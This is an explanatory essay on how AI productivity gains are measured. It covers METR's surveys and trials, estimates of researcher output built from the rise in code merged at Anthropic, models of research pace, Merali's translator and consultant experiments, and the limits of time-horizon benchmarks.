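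METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but the replies differed noticeably. They were still moderately correlated, and METR removed only 10 of the original 359 respondents for contradictory or impossible answers.

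Consistent answers can all be wrong in the same way. Looking back, respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, when AI was slowing them down. Respondents put the gain at 2 times in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times a year later, so they felt that AI was helping more. The survey can't establish how much of that change was real.

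METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans slightly towards thinking that their answers were more accurate because they knew about the first trial, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may be less suited to AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It concluded that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value.

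Respondents also said how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29%. This suggests that they weren't inflating their gains just to please the researchers, but it is hard to convert into productivity. Employers receive most of the benefit when staff produce more, so a worker might rationally offer much less than AI is worth. Another might pay because working with AI is more pleasant. METR considers the evidence weak, partly because it used an AI model to estimate salaries and some people offered more than their estimated pay. The question was also hypothetical, and METR suggests that a future survey should actually take AI away from some respondents for a month.

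Few of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. A low response rate can bias the result in either direction, but enthusiasts seem more likely than skeptics to finish a long questionnaire about AI.

### Which way each method errs

| Method | Substitute for work without AI | What inflates the gain | What hides some of it |
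|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters against non-adopters | Colleagues or similar projects | People adopt tools when they are busy | Non-adopters use AI unnoticed |
| Same person across weeks | That person's weeks without an agent | Weeks with more coding have more use and more output | Work done with an agent may merge in a later week |
| Transcripts or merged code | An AI model's estimate of the hours by hand | Extra tasks of little value, estimates that run high | AI help that leaves no trace in the record |
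| Survey | The worker's own guess | Optimism, keen respondents | Skeptics who correct too far |
| Trial in which people withhold tasks | Tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI | Misreported hours could do so | The tasks and people with the most to gain are missing |

The errors are probably largest for transcripts and surveys, which rely on guesses about how the work would have gone without AI. Comparisons of adopters with non-adopters deserve more weight because they use observed work from both groups, though their results depend on why people adopted AI when they did. Researchers don't understand any of these errors well enough to correct for them.

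The lower bound from METR's second trial and the upper bound from its transcripts apply to different groups. The trial covered open-source developers in late 2025, while the transcripts came from seven METR employees in January 2026 doing work they had chosen to give to an agent. The true gain for either group could lie outside the other group's bound. METR has suggested testing the transcript method against a randomized trial on the same people, but that would again require volunteers willing to work without AI.

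## How much more value does faster work produce?

Faster work usually adds less value than the speedup suggests, because people spend some of the time they save on things they would never have done by hand. Respondents to METR's survey reported smaller gains in value than in speed, and METR explains how the two are related in a separate note. The same reasoning applies to the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, a researcher there was probably getting around twice as much done as without AI, and research was speeding up by less than that.

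### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR defines three measures of uplift. *Old tasks* are the tasks a person would do in a typical day if AI did not exist, and *new tasks* are the ones they do when it is available, including any they do without it. Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Uplift in value compares the value of a day's work with and without AI, assuming the person chooses the best mix of tasks in each case.

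In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, four writing documents and four writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

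The old tasks took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks take eight hours and would have taken 12 by hand, an uplift of 50%. To calculate the uplift in value, METR needs a rule for what a mixture of documents and pull requests is worth, and it uses this one:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

Under this square-root rule, a day with no output is worth nothing, and each further item adds less than the one before. Doubling output from 16 items to 32 raises the value of a day by 41%, from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66.

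The three measures differ more when AI causes a larger change in how long tasks take relative to each other. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document takes one hour either way.

| | Pull request falls from 1 hour to ½ | Pull request falls from 5 hours to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
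| A day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 ÷ 6 hours = +33% | 8 ÷ 4.8 hours = +67% |
| Uplift in value | 5.66 ÷ 4 = +41% | 4 ÷ 1.79 = +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 ÷ 8 hours = +50% | 24 ÷ 8 hours = +200% |

In the second example, the choice of which tasks to time moves a correctly measured gain from 67% to 200%.

### Why value lies between the other two

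In the first example, the engineer could use AI to finish the old tasks in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same, producing 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, a third more of each. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much, which means value rises by at least 33%.

The upper limit on the increase in value is 50%. The new tasks would take 12 hours by hand, so the engineer could have done two thirds of them in an eight-hour day without AI. The engineer preferred to write four of each instead, so the old day must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new one.

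Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem. When coffee becomes cheap and tea doesn't, people buy more coffee. An index that prices last year's shopping basket misses what they gain by switching, and one that prices this year's basket exaggerates that gain, because people wouldn't have bought so much coffee at the old price. METR uses hours per task in place of prices. Uplift in value corresponds to a true cost-of-living index, which lies between the two basket measures. METR traces these inequalities to a 1924 paper by the economist Konüs.

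Where value falls between the limits depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. If every pull request needed exactly one document, the engineer would never change the mix, and all three measures would be 33%.

Both halves of the argument depend on two assumptions: that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. If people misjudge how much AI helps, the ordering may not hold. Suppose the engineer mistakenly believes that AI helps most with documents, and spends six hours on them and two on pull requests. The engineer finishes six documents and four pull requests, which would take ten hours by hand. Uplift on new tasks is then 25%, less than the 33% on old tasks, and value rises by only 22%. The developers in METR's first trial showed how easy it is to misjudge AI's usefulness.

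People may also use a tool that slows them down today because they expect to get better with it. And nobody has a standard way of dividing work into tasks, so a measured speedup may apply to only part of a category of work. A translator may work five times as fast on the paragraphs they paste into a chatbot, but not on all translation. METR makes this objection to a forecast by Tamkin and McCrory, which applied the speedup in observed conversations to whole categories of work. If people switch enough between tasks within a category, a huge speedup on the tasks they bring to the AI can come with almost no gain in value.

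### Work that people do because it is cheap

METR staff call a task that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Kwa lists some examples from METR: a chart of the dependencies among all of a project's tasks, a web page for watching long-running agents, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

With tasks like these, speed can rise greatly while value barely changes. An engineer might work seven hours as before and spend the eighth with an agent, building a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 47 hours instead of eight, so uplift on new tasks is nearly sixfold. But if the dashboard is worth no more than an ordinary hour of work, the day produced no more value than before.

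Kwa notes that this work must still be worth something if people use their time sensibly. Most METR staff get a speedup of less than 25 times on such tasks, so an hour spent on them with AI replaces at most 25 hours of work by hand. Staff could have spent that hour on ordinary coding instead. Each hour of work by hand that AI replaces must therefore be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of ordinary coding.

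Some work that was too expensive before AI is worth much more than that. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic report on how far AI has taken over the company's own development work, describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April. They cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to do that, so four years of salary overstates what the fixes were worth, but customers who had been running into those errors presumably benefited.

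### Eight times as much code

The eightfold figure comes from the same report. The lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. Kwa puts the number at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 8 times in the second quarter. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

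Anthropic refers to what "the typical engineer" merges, but Kwa points out that 8 is a ratio of averages. A few people who each run many agents could account for much of the rise. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the number of lines and not their quality. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for how many lines they write.

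Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown how badly people judge such gains.

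### From code to research output

Kwa tried to work out from the code alone how much more a researcher achieves. The starting point is a *production function*, a formula that turns quantities of input into a quantity of output. The simplest common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

*Y* = *C*^β × *O*^(1−β)

*Y* is a researcher's output, *C* is the code they produce and *O* is everything else they do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. All three are measured relative to their level before AI, so each started at 1. β is the share of working time spent on code before AI, which Kwa sets at one half.

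Now *C* rises to 8. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't speed up any of the other work, so *O* changes only if the researcher spends more or less time on it. Under Cobb-Douglas, the best division of time is still half and half. An hour of coding produces more code, but each line is worth less because there is more of it, and these two changes cancel exactly. *O* therefore stays at 1, and output is 8^½ × 1^½ = √8, or about 2.83 times what it was.

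The weakest assumption in this calculation is that researchers used to spend half their time on code. That figure is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable, and Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers spent a third of their time on code, output would have risen by a factor of 8^⅓, or 2. If they spent 70%, it would have risen by a factor of 4.3.

### If code can or cannot replace other work

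Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. They might instead be *complements*, like left and right shoes, so that extra code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. Or they might be *substitutes*, like butter and margarine, so that a researcher can try a hundred variants instead of working out which one is best. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution, covers all of these cases:

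*Y* = [β*C*^ρ + (1−β)*O*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. At 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If researchers divide their time in the best way, two equations follow:

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ−1)

Kwa wants to know *U*, the rise in a researcher's output. A researcher writes *g* times as much code per hour of coding, and nobody outside Anthropic has measured *g*. *M* is the factor by which total code rises, which Anthropic reports as 8. It differs from *g* because the hours people spend coding can change too.

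The equations are easy to solve when β is one half and σ is 2. The first becomes *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and the second becomes *g*² = 8*U*. Together they give *g*² = 4*g* + 4, so *g* is about 4.8 and *U* is about 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are close to these.

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time on code | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
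| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The result barely changes because any assumption about how code combines with other work must fit the eightfold rise in code. If code is a strong complement to other work, researchers want only a little more of it and soon turn to other tasks. They would merge eight times as much only if coding had become extraordinarily fast, which would leave them nearly the whole day for everything else. If code is a good substitute for other work, they code almost all day. Part of the rise then comes from longer hours of coding, so the speedup per hour must be modest.

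That the two effects cancel so neatly is luck. For small changes in σ, Kwa derives this approximation:

change in ln *U* ≈ β(1−β) × [−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2] × (σ−1)

The bracket is zero when ln *M* is 2, which makes *M* about 7.4. When *M* is 8, the bracket is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes a researcher's output by about 2%. If code had risen 4.4 times, *U* would fall from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 2.0 at σ = 2, a wider but still narrow range.

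If a unit of code were useless without a matching unit of other work (σ = 0), total code could grow only as much as the other work did. The researcher could at most double the time spent on other work, so total code could at most double, however fast coding became. Kwa rules this case out because code rose eightfold. Kwa also rejects values of σ below about 0.5, because they would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on code.

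Treating all code alike is another simplification. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script that will run once, more than code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa therefore built a version in which the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on the rest. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two kinds, an eightfold rise means that low-stakes code became 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. A researcher's output then rises by a factor of 2.49. Other plausible splits give factors between 2.33 and 2.66.

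### Is a line of code still worth as much?

All these estimates assume that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as an earlier one. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, output doubles when the amount of code quadruples, because √4 is 2. So if lines written in 2026 are worth less than half as much on average, researchers at Anthropic had not yet doubled their output.

AI may use more lines of code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing by it cuts the rise in code from 8 times to 4.4, and the model with two kinds of code then gives a range of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of about two, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026,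 when AI was already writing most of it and newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones. But that comparison of models is only an impression, and researchers who get code this fast may also have stopped reading it, leaving nothing to keep it short.

A lot of the new code may also be barely useful. The general formula accounts for some of this by assuming that each extra line is worth less than the last, but it doesn't account for people producing far more code than makes sense. Some of the code may also be unrelated to research. Anthropic sells software, and code that improves a product can be worth writing even if it doesn't speed up work on the next model.

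The deepest objection is to the assumption that researchers divide their time well. Kwa infers the value of code from how much of it they choose to produce, but they may be producing it because directing agents is fun or because the company encourages it. Someone who believes that judgment is a strict bottleneck in research could argue instead that code output should at most have doubled, so most of the extra code in the eightfold increase must be wasted. We can't tell from the total alone which of them is right.

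Kwa weighs all this and still thinks coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. Help with non-coding work would increase the gain. If AI made all that other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but objects to drawing so much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6. Rush's discounts are guesses, as Kwa's are, but they are plausible. Anthropic could narrow the range with data it already has, for instance by comparing how many lines its staff and its models use for the same function.

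### Faster researchers and faster research

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa's estimate and especially the staff poll are higher, but they measure something different. Progress also depends on computing power, so a team that has ideas and writes code twice as fast still has to wait for its experiments to run.

The statement comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's description of the model's abilities and risks. Progress on a combined index of many benchmarks had accelerated before that model, by between 1.86 and 4.3 times depending on where the company divided the trend. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, because the people behind the advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from the weaker models of the time. Several early reports that Mythos Preview had made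 a major discovery also proved overstated when the company looked into them, in some cases because the model had carried out a person's plan. Anthropic accepted that staff felt about four times as productive, but estimated that this raised the overall pace by less than a factor of two. It wrote that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

Ryan Greenblatt questioned that last estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of software research is:

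pace = *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

*L* is how many times faster researchers work, and *K* is the growth in computing power for experiments. If researchers work four times as fast with the same computers, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt thinks better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall AI progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast.

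| How much faster researchers work | Software research | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt's guess for April 2026) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times (staff survey) | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 40 times (ten times the survey figure) | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

So a researcher's output can more than double while the pace of progress stays well short of doubling, and Kwa and Anthropic can both be right. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace doubles when researchers' output rises a little over fivefold, which does not support Anthropic's claim that doubling it would take another tenfold gain. But the exponents are uncertain. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, and over that range a fourfold gain in researchers' output multiplies the overall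 pace by 1.3 to 2.1.

Greenblatt also complained that nobody outside the company knew what its staff had meant by "4×". They might have meant that AI was as useful as being able to do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which is a gain in value. They might have meant that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is uplift on new tasks and can be far larger. Or they might have meant that AI was as useful as having four times as many colleagues. Four people rarely get as much done as one person working four times as fast, because they have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others.

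Even if AI's contribution is limited, research can speed up further because computing power is also growing. Kwa notes that it has been tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even without AI. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, software research would be about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two.

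### What Anthropic has reported since April

Anthropic's position on the speedup from AI moved closer to a doubling during 2026, though its published wording changed less than its internal estimates. In July, Anthropic stated in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is a doubling of the pace. Its August risk report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which read that version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public report would have been more informative if it had described the speedup as "about two" rather than "less than two".

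Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, described the model's effect on research as "in line with current trends". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Opus 5.5, later that month, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The November card for Mythos 5.2 still placed the model below the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected to this because METR had just published an estimate of about two times.

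That estimate appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

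METR's figure is the best outside evidence on the pace of research at an AI company, but readers can't check most of it because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tasks mostly have clear right answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at work that doesn't.

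METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be four times as productive to achieve that, which is well above Kwa's figure of 2.5 for the spring. Newer models could explain part of the difference, and benchmark scores may be rising faster than the research behind them.

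METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't account for the acceleration, but the computing power used for experiments could explain another part of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy more computing power, since the researchers would otherwise sit waiting for results. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This is because, in Greenblatt's formula, doubling both researchers' speed and their computing power doubles the pace of research, but doubling their speed alone raises it by only 46%.

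In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their agents. If companies published the first two regularly, outsiders could estimate how much of any further acceleration comes from AI and how much from extra computers.

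## Do measured gains grow when models improve?

Measured gains grow when people get better models, but usually far more slowly than the models' test scores. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested this by randomly assigning professionals models of different strength. Translators worked faster and better with stronger models. For consultants, data analysts and managers, stronger models saved a modest amount of time at most and did not improve the finished work, even though the stronger models did much better work on their own.

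### Translators and thirteen models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and randomly assigned each translator to use one of 13 language models or no AI. The models differed in *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to build them, which is a rough guide to capability. All the translators worked on the same texts. Across successive trials, by contrast, the participants, the tasks and the help allowed to the control group often change along with the model.

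Each translator first translated one text without help, so that Merali could measure their skill, and then translated five more. Experienced translators graded the work on a seven-point scale, and a grade of six or more earned a $2 bonus. Across all 13 models, AI cut the average time by 31%, from ten minutes to just under seven. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points.

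This is good evidence that uplift rises with capability, but the rise is slow. Merali estimates that a model with about a hundredth of the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, would give more than half of its benefit. Most of the growth in benefit came from the slower translators. Those who had taken longer than the median on the first text saved 21.1% per tenfold increase in compute, while the faster ones saved 4.9%. A trial that recruited only fast translators could easily have missed the models' improvement.

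### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) again compared work done with 13 models to work done without AI. More than 500 professionals did tasks such as analyzing an experiment, evaluating a supplier's contract or making a project schedule in a spreadsheet. Each task took about 26 minutes and paid $15, or $30 if an expert rated the work at least five out of seven.

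The paper's main finding is that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, but the method inflates this figure. Merali dated each model by how many months after ChatGPT's November 2022 launch it was released, and entered the people without AI at month zero. The slope of the fitted line therefore mixes the benefit of having any model with the benefit of having a newer one. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes without AI and 24 minutes with a model from either month 12 or month 24. A straight line fitted to three groups of equal size would fall by three minutes a year, even though the newer model is no better than the older one.

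Comparing only the AI users avoids this problem. Among them, a tenfold increase in compute cut the time by about 6%, half the reduction among translators. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 16% less time to 6% more, so the result is consistent with a gain as large as the translators' or with no gain.

Merali also reports that access to any model raised earnings per minute by 81%. Yet the average time fell by only about two and a half minutes out of 27, which could be chance. Both can be true because a few very fast workers can sharply raise average earnings per minute. If two people each spend 30 minutes on a task that pays $15, both earn $0.50 a minute. If AI lets one finish in five minutes while the other takes 50, the average time falls by only 8%, but average earnings per minute more than triple, to $1.65. The 81% also depends on a baseline of $0.69 a minute from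 the regression. Against the control group's plain average of $0.98, the gain would be 57%.

AI helped more with analysis and writing than with tasks that required several steps in other software. It raised total pay, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks and $0.34 on the multi-step tasks. The gap is partly due to the interface, because the models ran in a plain chat window and could not operate a spreadsheet or send an email, both of which current agents can do.

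It is less clear whether newer models also improved faster at analysis. In the basic estimates, analytical tasks took 10.7% less time for each year of model progress, and other tasks took 4.8% less. When Merali adjusts for participants' background and familiarity with AI, the gap narrows to 10.5% versus 9.6%.

### Good answers that people made worse

Merali also had experts grade the work models did alone on the analytical tasks. These grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above six out of seven. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had.

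People using the weaker models improved on what the AI could do by itself, but those using the strongest handed in work that was worse than the AI's own. This lost them money, because a grade of five would have doubled their pay. Merali concludes that users bring good output back down towards their own level. But they may never have seen the better answer. A participant who asks the model about one paragraph at a time gets different help from a researcher who gives it the whole assignment. Similarly, patients in Bean and colleagues' medical trial left out symptoms that the test questions had included.

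Either way, a trial that measured only the finished work would have shown no difference between a model that performed about as well as an unaided professional and one that performed far better. The translators' grades did rise with better models, perhaps because the text they paste in contains almost all the information needed to translate it.

Both experiments used models from before 2026. METR's pilot compared two 2026 models and found a much larger difference. People with Claude Fable 5 took 44% less time than people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. An agent could do much of the pilot's task alone, whereas Merali's participants had to read the assignment, talk to a chatbot and put the answer together themselves. A better model can save more time when it does a larger share of the work.

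### How the rest of a job limits the gain

Nadia, the claims analyst, spends two hours reading each file and two hours writing the report. If AI makes the writing five times as fast, and we ignore the time for checking, each case takes two hours and 24 minutes instead of four hours, so she works 1.67 times as fast. If a later model makes the writing fifty times as fast, each case still takes about two hours and two minutes, and she works 1.96 times as fast as she did without AI. The tenfold increase in writing speed between the two models raises her output per hour by less than a fifth.

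If AI makes a share *p* of a job *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by this factor:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Even if the writing took no time at all, Nadia could only double her speed.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Five times as fast | Fifty times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
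| 50% | 1.67 times | 1.96 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.78 times | 4.63 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 4.17 times | 14.5 times | 20 times |

A model that helps with more of the job raises the measured gain more than one that does the same part faster. If AI could also help with most of the reading, so that it covered 80% of the job at only five times the speed, Nadia would work 2.78 times as fast. Measured gains can therefore stay almost flat for years and then climb quickly once models take over the last slow steps.

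The formula also makes it hard to infer capability from uplift. Suppose a trial of Nadia's job gave an unusually narrow confidence interval, from 1.82 to 1.98 times as fast. Her writing alone could then be anywhere from 10 to about 100 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that extra writing can't replace careful reading. If it could, Nadia would gain more.

Scientists seem to be running into such a limit. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week would then get through 52 hours' worth of work, a gain of about 16%.

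Gamble (2026) writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This would be expected if AI speeds up generating hypotheses more than testing them, though some of the new hypotheses may not be worth testing. The scientists also spent a lot of time checking AI output, and Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation. Hall likewise reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble in an interview that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well.

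The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Google also sells AI, though it has little reason to exaggerate the backlogs.

Usage records suggest the same thing. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. A model ten times as good at summarizing papers would do little for a biologist whose cells take three weeks to grow.

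OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar limit inside the company. Its researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents harder tasks. But OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than those measures because other steps can delay it.

### Direct tests over the same period

Tests of the models alone avoid these limits, and their results have risen much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of tasks AI agents can do by how long skilled people need to do them. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

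GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

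According to estimates in METR's survey, the value people produced with AI, relative to working without it, rose by only about half in the year to March 2026. METR's two developer trials also suggest that uplift improved during 2025. Uplift and capability therefore both rose, but judging by uplift alone would make capability growth seem far slower than it was.

The same tenfold increase in time horizon can reflect different amounts of improvement in a model, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent gains in horizon were harder to achieve than early ones, but a logarithmic chart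 hides this because it shows equal multiples as equal steps.

The horizons themselves are also uncertain, more so than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the differences between the people METR tested could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

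Scores on mathematics tests rose even more steeply. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. The best score on its top tier was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. A press-release writing task has the same weakness when the releases are already so good that a good writer cannot improve them.

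### Why the tests can overstate usefulness

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, which most jobs lack. The people whose times served as the human baseline were also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or outside contractors and notes that someone who knows a project well would often be faster. This fits the slowdown among experienced maintainers in METR's first developer trial.

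Measured performance also depends on how the work is scored. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. They have also done poorly on tasks for which nobody can write such a check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for the November update, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

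Company data from the same month suggest how large the difference can be. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference*, the software that runs a finished model. Completing about half of roughly three-hour tasks is far short of completing half of roughly 40-hour tasks.

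*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at a stricter threshold, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. These estimates are not METR measurements but conversions of a general index of benchmark scores into hours, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Companies may also count a task as a failure just because a researcher stepped in to answer a question.

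The internal data are closer to what an employer would experience, but they aren't a better measure of capability. An agent can fail because it lacks information, such as a decision made last month that nobody told it about, so a better-organized company might get more from the same model. True capability is probably closer to the test results than to the internal data for work with checkable answers. For work that depends on judgment, METR's results give little reason to expect a week-long horizon.

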